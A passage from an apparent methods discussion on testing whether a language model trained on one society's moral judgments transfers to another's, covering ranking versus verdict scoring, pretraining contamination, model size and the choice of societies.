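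Scoring rankings separately from verdicts would also help. If a model trained on A puts B's acts in the right order but calls too many of them acceptable, the two societies may differ only in strictness, as countries did on the trolley problem. A few of B's judgments would then be enough to correct the model's threshold for what is acceptable. If the order is also wrong, the societies probably attend to different facts or weigh them differently.

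The main difficulty is that a large model may predict B's view of theft almost perfectly even with no moral training, because ordinary text contains so many moral judgments, including some from B. The denominator of T would then be close to zero, and researchers couldn't tell where the model's knowledge came from. A small model trained only on text from society A would avoid most of this problem, but it would understand less, so some of its errors would come from poor comprehension. Researchers could estimate how many by testing it on new judgments from A.

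The choice of societies matters as much as the method. Successful transfer from the United States to Canada would be weak evidence of a universal core, because the two countries share a language and much of their media and history. Transfer to a society with little outside contact would be much stronger evidence, but online crowdsourcing seldom reaches people in such societies.
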